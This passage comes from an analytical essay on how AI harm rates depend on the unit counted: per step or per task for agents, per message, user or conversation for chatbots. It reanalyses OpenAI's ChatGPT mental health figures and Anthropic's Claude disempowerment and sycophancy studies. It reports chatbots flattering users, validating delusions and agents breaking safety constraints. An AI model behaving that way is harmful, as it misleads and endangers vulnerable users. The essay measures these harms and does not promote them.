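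For a fixed rate per step, clustering lowers the rate per task. Errors that cause further errors are still a danger in long tasks, but the extra errors also raise the rate per step. If 0.1% is the chance of a *first* failure at each step, given that the task has gone well so far, then the 26% is exact, whatever happens after that failure.

Steps may also be the wrong unit to count. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) shows that the risk of a violation depends on how many safety-critical opportunities a task contains, meaning points at which the agent could break a safety constraint. Exposure therefore matters within a single task too. Suppose that a 300-step task has ten such points, each with a 3% risk. The chance of a violation is again 26%. If a longer task has 600 steps but the same ten points, the chance stays at 26%, whereas the calculation by steps would have predicted 45%.

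It is not yet clear whether risk stays constant through a task. The best data are on agents' failures to complete their work, which differ from safety failures but raise the same problem. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used results from METR, which measures how long a task agents can complete. A constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord had dropped this hypothesis after new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk falls as a task proceeds. The analysis gave a shape parameter of about 0.6, where 1 would mean a constant risk. With that shape, a 26% failure rate at 300 steps would grow to about 37% at 600, compared with 45% if the risk were constant.

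Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves can't establish how risk changes within a task. Suppose that every task has a constant risk but some tasks are much riskier than others. Agents usually fail early on the risky tasks, so the risk appears to fall with length even though it is constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish this effect from a risk that falls within tasks. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of cases all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result, compared with about 60% predicted if the runs were independent. Zhao's estimates for five leading models in METR's older data are evidence against a risk that falls or stays constant within tasks, but they depend on further assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human working times. Extending a failure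 rate from short tasks to long ones by formula would be unwise until someone observes the same task at several lengths.

*SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, reports safety both per run of a task and per event that triggers a safety check. On one collection of tasks, the share of runs with at least one violation rose from 12% for the simplest tasks to 60% for the longest. Unsafe time per triggering event fell as the tasks got longer, however, because longer tasks contain more such events and so have a larger denominator.

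Some companies can't convert a rate per call into a rate per task. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its API, and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But it can't reliably link separate API requests into one session. For a task with 50 calls, a rate of 0.8% per call would mean a 33% chance of at least one irreversible action if calls were independent, and anything from 0.8% to 40% if they weren't. Anthropic also points out that a random sample of calls over-represents long tasks. A coding job with 200 calls is 40 times as likely to supply any given call in the sample as a booking with five.

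The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting violations both by step and by task. Counts by step help engineers find the tool or action that causes violations. Counts by task suit release decisions, because harm in high-risk fields usually comes from a whole episode, such as a completed workflow or a clinical recommendation.

### The statistical error of counting messages

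Messages from the same user tend to resemble one another, so a million messages contain less information than a million independent observations. If all 50 harmful messages in a sample came from five people, the analyst has effectively observed five cases, and one more or one fewer such person would change the rate by a fifth.

The design effect measures how much this matters. Let m be the number of messages per user and ρ the correlation between two messages from the same user. At ρ = 0 they are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 a user's messages are either all harmful or all harmless. Nie and colleagues give the variance of one user's average as σ²((1 − ρ)/m + ρ), where σ² is the variance of a single message. If the messages were independent, it would be σ²/m. Dividing the first by the second gives:

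design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a company samples 100,000 messages, 50 from each of 2,000 users, with a within-user correlation (ρ) of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the sample is about as precise as 17,000 independent messages. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 5.9, or about 2.4. For a harm rate of 0.5%, the 95% confidence interval widens from 0.46–0.54% to 0.39–0.61%.

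If the measured rate then falls to 0.42% the next quarter, in a new sample of the same size, the probability of so large a change by chance alone is below 1%, assuming that messages are independent. With the design effect included, the probability is above 25%, so an improvement announced by the company might well be noise.

Collecting more messages from the same people adds little precision. At ρ = 0.1, even an unlimited number of messages from one user gives only as much information as ten independent ones. The simple formula assumes that everyone sends the same number of messages. When a few people send most of them, m has to be an average weighted by messages. For the 900 light and 100 heavy users above, the ordinary average is 24.5 messages and the weighted one is 164, which raises the design effect from 3.4 to 17 at the same ρ.

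The problem is familiar from tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage of text. On one of these, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the questions gave about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions. The gap can be larger in chat logs. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found that allowing for repeat users multiplied one standard error by 6.55. *evalci* (2026) points out that many published results have no error bars.

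The usual remedy is to treat the user as the unit when calculating the error, even if the rate itself is per message. The same applies to experiments that randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare rates per page or per message, a case that *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) works through. A weaker remedy is to put less trust in significance tests. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations from four countries, does this because its data came from a small and demographically skewed set of users. It treats its p-values as indicative only and relies on the size of each effect and on agreement between countries. These remedies make the stated uncertainty more realistic, but they don't correct a bias in who the users are.

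### Harms that no single message contains

All these conversions assume that a labeller can recognise a harmful message by reading it on its own, which isn't possible for some harms. Suppose a user suspects a neighbour of spying on him, and a chatbot replies 40 times over a week that his worry is understandable. Each reply might pass a reasonable safety check. The rate per message would then be zero, even if the exchange as a whole had strengthened a delusion.

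Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, argues that mental health risk often accumulates without a single tipping point. People can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from others even if the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. Yet most safety tests score only the last message of a short script. Newer multi-turn tests tend to use five turns, whereas the harmful exchanges that clinicians hear about often run to hundreds over days or weeks. Morrin describes a 16-year-old who died by suicide after exchanging more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

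Morrin wants the whole dialogue to be the basic unit of evaluation. Researchers would report when warning signs first appear, whether the chatbot challenges false beliefs, and how long its safety measures last. They would also calibrate short tests against long, realistic conversations.

The article is an argument, and its cases can't show how common such harm is, but the pattern has some experimental support. In the simulated mental health chats of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), scores for concerning chatbot behaviour rose as conversations went on. Some conversations escalated gradually, some escalated soon after the first turn and stayed bad, and some got worse and then recovered. A test that scored only the last message could pass a conversation that recovered, despite the concerning behaviour in the middle.

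Counting flagged messages can also draw attention away from vulnerable users. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companion chatbots, found that the psychologically healthy group contributed the largest share of flagged exchanges. Vulnerable users had fewer, in a less regular pattern. The chatbots did not reliably deflect the rare prompts about self-harm.

In other cases a single message causes the harm, but only earlier messages reveal that it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) explains that a request may look ordinary until someone reads it alongside earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, which can be in a separate conversation. OpenAI therefore introduced safety summaries, short factual notes on earlier context that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern.

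OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations that it had designed to resemble high-risk situations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. When the signs of risk were spread over several conversations, the improvements for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI gives no starting levels, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% safe responses, or from 60% to 90%. The gains still suggest that the earlier system missed many cases where the danger was visible only from context.

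A labeller that reads one message at a time would miss the same cases. If it sees only an innocent-looking question and a helpful answer, it adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. A labeller that reads whole conversations still misses the danger if the warning came in an earlier one.

The unit of counting also changes the rate for agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that the reference labels for individual steps marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct. An auditor had to examine the agent's whole course of action to catch most of them.

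Larger units also have problems. A long conversation has more chances to go wrong, so the rate per conversation will rise if conversations get longer. Even a complete transcript doesn't show what happened to the person. Morrin points out that two users may write similar things in very different states of mind. The article therefore proposes moving the debate "from anecdotes to denominators" by asking patients to consent to donate their transcripts, which researchers would link to health records.

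### The case for counting messages

Despite these limits, Akpinar and colleagues make a good case for labelling single replies. They look for eight chatbot behaviours that could plausibly contribute to harm, such as claiming to be conscious, offering itself as a substitute for human relationships, or promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence. They don't try to detect the harm itself, which depends on the user's circumstances and may take weeks to develop.

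Using a language model to judge every reply for every behaviour is expensive, so Akpinar and colleagues first run a simple classifier and send the judge only the replies it flags as suspicious. On a sample of ordinary chats, this cut calls to the judge by 97.1%. Against labels from a human annotator, the combined system had an average precision of 86% and recall of 76%, so about one flag in seven was wrong and the system missed about a quarter of the true cases.

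Privacy is also an obstacle to measuring rates per user. The detectors flag only what the chatbot wrote, not what the user wrote. To calculate a yearly rate per user, the company would have to keep sensitive labels attached to each account for twelve months. Akpinar and colleagues warn against using their detections to judge individual users.

The developer can also change replies more directly than any other part of the exchange. The share of users affected may rise because people chat more or because more of them arrive in distress. Such changes can affect the rate per reply too, but longer use alone doesn't raise it if the model performs equally well throughout.

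The company can still use message labels to count larger units. If each label carries a conversation number, the company can later count conversations with one flag, with five, or with several in a row. It can't recover these patterns from a total per user. Akpinar and colleagues propose aggregating message labels in this way, although they acknowledge that researchers haven't yet established which patterns predict harm to people.

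A detector's errors accumulate over a user's messages. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, someone who receives 1,000 harmless messages in a year has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. A detector that is accurate enough to measure the rate per message may therefore be useless for measuring the share of users who receive at least one harmful message in a year.

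## OpenAI's mental health figures per user and per message

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of ChatGPT users and the share of messages that show signs of three mental health problems: psychosis or mania (a loss of touch with reality, or a spell of abnormally high mood and energy), suicidal thoughts or plans, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. These estimates are the clearest published case of one phenomenon measured with two denominators.

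The announcement contains only percentages. The last column below converts the user shares into people, using the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced earlier that month.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
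| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Psychosis and mania look seven times rarer by message than by user, and emotional reliance looks five times rarer.

The rows can't be added up, because some users show signs of more than one problem. The number of users with signs of at least one could be from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all.

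### Flagged messages per flagged user

The formula that links message rates to user rates can be rearranged:

flagged messages per flagged user = share of messages flagged × messages per user ÷ share of users flagged

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of messages per user. United Nations University gives mid-2025 totals of over 2.5 billion messages a day and over 700 million weekly users, which works out to about 25 messages per user per week. The study behind those totals, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), covers the consumer product up to July, so this average is a few months older than the mental health shares.

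For psychosis or mania, the result is about 3.6 flagged messages a week per flagged user (0.01% × 25 ÷ 0.07%). For emotional reliance, it is 5 (0.03% × 25 ÷ 0.15%).

Rounding makes both results imprecise. A share reported as 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the 3.6 could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.4. The same calculation gives a range of 4.2 to 5.8 for emotional reliance. Since the ranges overlap, the figures can't show which problem recurs more often in the same person. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether its "messages" include ChatGPT's replies; if they do, both results double.

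The number of suicide-related messages per user can't be calculated exactly, because OpenAI defined the two shares differently. The user share covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation, which can mean thoughts without a plan. The formula gives 8.3 messages per user, but some of those messages came from people who gave only implicit signs and so aren't counted in the 0.15% of users. Using the narrow definition for both shares would reduce the number of messages, and using the wide one for both would increase the number of users. Either change can only lower the result, so 8.3 is an upper bound.

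Flagged users could also differ widely in how many flagged messages they sent. The average would still be 3.6 if 90 of every 100 users sent one message and the other ten sent 27 each. Those ten would need a different kind of help from the other 90, but OpenAI published no breakdown of messages per user.

### "Extremely rare" and "more than a million"

OpenAI said that conversations raising safety concerns, such as psychosis or suicidal thinking, are "extremely rare". It mainly argued that signs appearing in one message in 10,000 are hard to study by sampling, so it also relies on tests built from difficult cases. It added that distress exists in every society and that a growing user base will include some people in distress.

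Journalists multiplied the percentages by the number of users. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) and ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) put the resulting count in their headlines. Platformer, a technology newsletter, acknowledged in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* that the percentages may look low but called the numbers "disturbingly large in absolute terms". Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' technology use at the University of California, San Francisco, made the same point about the 0.07% in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*.

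Both descriptions are arithmetically fair, though "extremely rare" suits the message figures better than the user figures, since 0.15% of weekly users is one in 667. OpenAI applied the phrase to conversations but published no figure for the share of conversations affected. The units are easy to mix up. The technology news site DIGIT, for example, reported the 0.05% of messages as 0.05% of conversations.

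A head count doesn't show how much distress ChatGPT causes, either. The 1.2 million may include many people who were already suicidal when they first opened the app, though Dawn presented the disclosure as a statement about the scale on which AI can worsen mental health problems. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on psychosis associated with AI use, notes that the 560,000 figure similarly doesn't distinguish cases of psychosis from delusions linked to the chatbot.

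Comparing the figures with the general population is inconclusive. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, but that is a yearly share. For a fixed set of users, a weekly share of 0.15% could correspond to a yearly share of anywhere from 0.15% to 7.8%, depending on how often the same users are counted again. People can also have such thoughts without typing them into a chatbot.

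### What detection errors could do to the estimates

OpenAI called its prevalence figures an initial analysis and warned that even small differences in measurement can change them significantly. It accepts some false positives so that its system catches a useful share of the real cases. How far this distorts a count depends on precision, the share of flagged users who really show the signs, and on recall, the share of real cases that the system finds:

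true number = flagged number × precision ÷ recall

If the 560,000 are raw flags, the true number would be 350,000 at a precision of 50% and a recall of 80%, but 896,000 at a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%. OpenAI published neither precision nor recall for these estimates, and didn't state whether it had corrected for false positives and missed cases.

False flags distort the user figure more than the message figure because each message a user sends is another chance to be flagged by mistake. Suppose one flagged message is enough to count a user, and a tenth of the messages flagged for psychosis or mania are mistakes scattered at random. Those mistakes would make up 0.001% of all messages and, at 25 messages per user, affect about 0.025% of users. Removing them would lower the message share by a tenth but the user share by more than a third, from 0.07% to 0.045%.

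### The 65% to 80% cuts in undesired responses

OpenAI's announcement opened with a figure about ChatGPT's replies rather than its users, a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fall short of its desired behaviour. OpenAI estimated the reduction from live traffic, comparing the 3 October update of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with the 15 August version.

OpenAI also ran an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each topic, and asked clinicians to compare the new model's responses with those of GPT-4o, an older model. The three methods gave quite different cuts:

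| Topic | Live traffic | Automated test of hard cases | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 65% | 89% (failures fell from 73% to 8%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

The automated tests for mental health and emotional reliance in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) consist of cases that older models failed, so an old model is bound to score badly on them. They therefore probably exaggerate the gain in ordinary use. The weakness of the clinicians' results is that pairs of experts agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

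ABC7 Bay Area mistook a test score for a rate in actual use when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. The 9% is the failure rate on the hard suicide test, which scored overall compliance with OpenAI's guidelines, not just whether ChatGPT directed people to resources.

The live failure rate is unknown because OpenAI published the size of the cuts without the starting rates. A 65% cut could be a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. With 800 million users sending 25 messages each a week, 0.05% of messages comes to 10 million a week with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If each received one reply, there would be 700,000 inadequate replies a week after the update at a 7% failure rate, or 70,000 at 0.7%.

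For psychosis and mania, OpenAI's denominator is "challenging conversations", so growth in harmless use can't have produced the improvement. OpenAI doesn't state a denominator for suicide or emotional reliance. If it divided by all traffic, growth in harmless use could have contributed, but not much in a few weeks. Harmless use would have had to nearly triple ChatGPT's total traffic to produce a 65% fall by itself.

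### How much growth would cancel the improvement

If the failure rate falls by a fraction c, the number of undesired responses returns to its old level once at-risk responses have grown by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − c)

For a 65% cut, the factor is 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9. For an 80% cut, it is 5.

ChatGPT's growth over 2025 came close to the lower of these. Mengesha and colleagues, whose outside estimate of harm builds on OpenAI's 0.15%, collected reports of 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and about 850 million in December. If at-risk use grew at the same rate, this 2.8-fold growth would cancel almost all of a 65% cut.

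But that comparison uses a full year's growth and an improvement measured only from August. ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 to more than 900 million by late February 2026, or by about 29%, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If at-risk use grew at the same rate, the number of undesired responses would still have fallen by 55%. User growth alone would cancel the improvement only if ChatGPT reached about two billion weekly users.

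However, at-risk use can grow faster than the number of users. OpenAI reported with its 2025 usage study that groups of existing users become more active over time. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of consumer use. If distress appears only in non-work messages, and at a constant rate, this shift raises the at-risk share of messages by about a third. Coding traffic changes the mix in the opposite direction and dilutes the at-risk share.

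Even if another shift of that size had followed the update, on top of the 29% growth in users, the number of undesired responses would still be about 40% below its August level. So the number probably fell over those months, if OpenAI's estimate of the cut is right and later models kept the improvement.

### The missing figures over time

The day after the announcement, The New York Times published an opinion article by Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI. Adler objected that the company had published its prevalence figures "without comparison to rates from the past few months", as quoted in Deepfake Watch's *OpenAI Promises User Protection While Racing Toward Erotica*. In an edited reprint, DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he asks for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and notes that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish regular reports on other safety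 data.

Adler had also warned earlier that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* presents this warning alongside the 65% to 80% figure from the subtitle of OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI must have had access to some earlier data, because it could not have estimated a reduction since August without some measure of how the August model had behaved. Two of the tests in OpenAI's addendum did not exist when that model came out, and the company ran them on it afterwards. It could presumably have applied its new classifiers to older conversations in the same way, at least to those it had kept.

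Adler asked whether things had improved, and prevalence over time would answer only part of that question. Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release new data within six months or a year to show whether changes to the model had lowered the prevalence of the harms. That is a more reasonable test for emotional reliance than for suicidal thoughts, whose prevalence depends largely on who uses ChatGPT. Failure rates over time, together with absolute counts, would be more informative. If the 0.15% share had stayed constant while weekly users grew from 800 million to 900 million, the number of people in that group would have risen from 1.2 million to 1.35 million.

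OpenAI does not appear to have published a second set of prevalence figures. The February 2026 update gives the new user total and describes work on tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May 2026, OpenAI reported gains on difficult test conversations, again without prevalence figures. *An Echo Chamber of One*, from August, still uses the percentages from October 2025.

In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Both figures measure exposure, not distress or bad replies. Nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) from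 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). OpenAI offers this as evidence that its measures work, but many chats would have ended within five minutes anyway, so the figure needs a comparison with similar chats that had no reminder.

OpenAI has cautioned that any future prevalence figures may not be directly comparable with the old ones, because its definitions and detection tools keep changing. It could solve much of this problem by running the old and new tools on the same sample of conversations and publishing both results.

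## Harm rates by type of use in Claude conversations

OpenAI published its mental health figures for ChatGPT as a whole, without breaking down the risk by type of use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides such a breakdown for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The researchers classified about 1.5 million conversations from the consumer service Claude.ai, dated 12 to 19 December 2025.

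The study looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead the user to believe something false (reality distortion), adopt a value judgment that isn't really their own (value judgment distortion), or act against their own values (action distortion). It rates the potential for each as none, mild, moderate or severe. If Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, the potential for reality distortion is severe. The study measures potential because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values or what they did next.

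### How the study classified conversations

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first screened the 1,499,397 conversations. It discarded those that were plainly irrelevant, such as requests to debug code, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233 (7.35%). The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining conversations, but the denominator still included the discarded ones.

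Sharma and colleagues tested the first step by running both Haiku and Opus on 5,000 conversations. Haiku discarded 11.7% of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential. If Haiku misses the same share in ordinary traffic, the true rates are about 13% higher than the published ones.

To test Opus, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for kinds of distortion and four for circumstances that may make harm more likely, such as a vulnerable user. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A one-level difference can still affect the study's rates by type of use, because they count only conversations rated moderate or higher, and one level separates mild from moderate. Anthropic's summary of the study puts mild reality distortion potential at about 1 in 60 conversations and moderate at about 1 in 245. If one in ten of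 the mild cases should have been moderate, the number of moderate cases would rise by about 40%. The paper warns against treating its rates as high-precision estimates.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, compared with about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Including moderate cases reverses the order, with 13,172 conversations (0.88%) for action distortion, 7,883 (0.53%) for value judgments and 7,200 (0.48%) for reality distortion.

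Evidence that a user had adopted a false belief was rarer, at 0.048% of conversations, and evidence that a user had taken an action they regretted was rarer still, at 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates. For example, someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never go back to the chat to mention it.

These rates depend on users as well as on Claude. Under the study's rules, a conversation can receive a mild rating because the user keeps asking Claude to settle a trivial question of values, even if Claude responds properly.

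### Personal conversations and software

The rates vary enormously by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health and about society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of conversations, the rate was below 1%. Anthropic's description of the chart gives slightly higher figures for the riskiest subjects:

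| Subject | Conversations with moderate or severe potential | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% | under 8% |
| Society and culture | 6.2% | under 8% |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% | under 8% |
| Legal and government | 3% | under 8% |
| Business and finance | 1.2% | 26% |
| Creative arts | under 1% | 14% |
| Education and career | under 1% | 38% |
| Science and technology | under 1% | 17% |
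| Software development | near 0% | 40% |

The shares add up to well over 100% because one conversation can have several subjects. A conversation about planning a start-up that sells an app, for example, might count under both business and software. The shares therefore can't serve as weights in the formula for the overall rate. The only split without overlap is between software and everything else.

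The study gives no combined rate for the three kinds of distortion, but its counts limit the possible range. The share of all conversations with moderate or severe potential for at least one kind is 0.88% if the three groups overlap as much as possible and 1.88% if they don't overlap at all. The 8% rate for relationships is therefore about four to nine times the average.

Suppose software grows from 40% to 60% of conversations while the rates in software and in the rest of the traffic stay the same. Software carries almost no risk, so nearly all the potential comes from the other conversations, whose share falls from 60% to 40%. The overall rate therefore falls by a third, from 0.88% to 0.59% at the lower limit or from 1.88% to 1.26% at the upper limit. If the rate in software were 0.1% instead of zero, the overall rate would still fall by about 30%.

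Software's share of conversations could rise from 40% to 60% without people having fewer conversations about their marriages. This would happen if software conversations grew from 40 to 90 for every 60 other conversations.

A much smaller shift towards personal subjects has a similar effect in the other direction. If five percentage points of traffic moved from software to relationships, where the rate is 8%, the overall rate would rise by 0.4 points, a relative increase of between 21% and 45%.

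The mix also matters when a rate from one service is applied to another. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. They call 100 million conservative, given ChatGPT's size. But an unusually large share of Claude's conversations are about software. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025. If Claude's software conversations contain no severe cases, the rate in the other 60% is 0.076% ÷ 0.6, or 0.127%. A chatbot with Claude's behaviour and only 4.2% software would then have about 121,000 severe cases a day, over 50% more than the original estimate. The comparison is rough, since one share counts messages and the other conversations, and ChatGPT's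 models may behave quite differently from Claude.

### Flattery in requests for advice

Anthropic's later study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found differences of a similar size for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. It started with a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and in roughly 38,000 of these, people were asking what they should do in their own lives. A classifier was then used to detect sycophancy.

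Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Each conversation was counted in only one category, so the categories' shares can be used as weights. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but a third of the sycophantic ones. The average rate for the other subjects works out to about 7%. If the share about relationships doubled to 24%, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11%, even if the model's behavior stayed the same.

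Dividing the same 3,400 or so sycophantic conversations by all 639,000 conversations gives a far lower rate, about 0.5%. The classifier covered only requests for guidance, so this rate leaves out any sycophancy in other conversations, such as praise for bad code.

Anthropic suggests that Claude is more often sycophantic in conversations about relationships partly because users push back more there, in 21% of conversations compared with 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. At those rates, the extra pushback would account for only about half a percentage point (6% × 9 points) of the 18-point gap. Most of the gap must have another cause, unless pushback has a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships than on average.

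### The rise over time in rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues couldn't repeat their December measurements for earlier months. They instead classified 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps longer. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

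The denominator of this trend is rated conversations, which differ a lot from ordinary ones. In the validation test, Haiku kept about 22% of rated conversations as possibly relevant, three times the 7.35% it kept in the December sample. By November, about 5% of rated conversations showed mild reality distortion potential, compared with 1.7% of ordinary ones a month later. The paper advises against comparing these levels but describes the trend within rated conversations as informative.

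The trend may also reflect changes in why people rate conversations. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, of which 300 have disempowerment potential and 6,000 are coding conversations rated on whether the code worked. A better model then makes working code unremarkable, so users rate only 3,000 coding conversations. The same 300 conversations now make up 4.3% of the ratings instead of 3%.

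The ratings suggest that something like this happened. Thumbs up rose from 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If the only change was that people gave fewer thumbs down, the total number of ratings fell by about 10%. If none of the missing ratings involved disempowerment, the same number of risky conversations would then have made up an 11% larger share of rated conversations.

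Sharma and colleagues name a changing mix of subjects as another possible cause, and they check it. Over the period, all six of the riskiest subjects gained share among the rated conversations, while software lost share. But the rates also rose within those six, so the mix can't explain the whole increase. The rate probably rose within software too, because the months when software's share was lowest tended to have the highest rates of disempowerment potential within software (a correlation of −0.92).

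This check does not fully adjust for the change in subject mix. The paper gives no standardised rate and doesn't separate the effect of changing shares from the effect of changing rates within subjects, so it is unclear how much of the rise would remain if the shares were fixed. Since the riskiest subjects were growing, that rise would be smaller than the published one.

The check also doesn't account for changes in who the users are. Signs of vulnerability increased more than any of the other three risk factors. More vulnerable people may have started rating conversations, or the same people may have become more willing to talk about their troubles. Either would raise the rate within a subject even if Claude answered as before. The paper can't tell these explanations apart. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, as the paper notes, but it took several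 months, which a new model alone wouldn't easily explain. The trend is a good reason to look for a problem with the models, but it is only weak evidence of one.

### How much the mix of use has changed

The mix of AI use has shifted by amounts comparable to a jump in software's share from 40% to 60%. Non-work messages grew from about half to more than 70% of consumer ChatGPT use. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they increased about eightfold between June 2024 and July 2025, while work messages more than tripled. United Nations University reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%.

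*How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), a different paper from OpenAI's similarly named usage study, found that the split between work and non-work use had been stable since mid-2024 in three of the four countries. In Brazil, the non-work share rose from about half in early 2023 to roughly 80%. Personal use rose in all four countries, so use can change in ways that matter for safety even when the work share is stable, such as when personal questions replace students' homework.

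OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT was making and analysing images and other media, which accounted for 7.8% of messages. People over 35 also sent a larger share of messages than a year earlier in nearly every country, and in France and Czechia their share grew by more than ten percentage points. After such a shift in age, a harm that mostly affects teenagers would look rarer per message even if just as many teenagers suffered it.

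Management tasks fell from 5% to 3% of Claude use between January and August 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. They were back at 5% in February 2026, according to the March 2026 report of the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's regular study of how people use Claude. The same report shows that personal use of Claude.ai grew from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%.

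The disempowerment sample dates from between those two months. If all the disempowerment potential were in personal conversations, the rise in their share from 35% to 42% would alone raise the overall rate by a fifth. Anthropic attributes the change partly to student holidays and partly to an influx of more casual users. The newest users had 44% of their conversations about personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. A chatbot's reported rate may therefore worsen for a while after it attracts many new users.

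The mix of uses varies even within a week. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If the harm rate were 2% in personal conversations and 0.2% in others (invented figures), the overall rate would be 0.83% on weekdays and nearly 1.1% at weekends. Samples used to compare different periods should at least contain the same number of weekends.

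### Coding outside the chat window

Anthropic reports that the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API between August 2025 and February 2026. Much of the API's coding comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An 18% fall would reduce the software share in the disempowerment study from 40% to about 33%. If the rate for each type of use stayed the same, the overall disempowerment rate on Claude.ai would then rise by about 12%, because the remaining chats are more personal.

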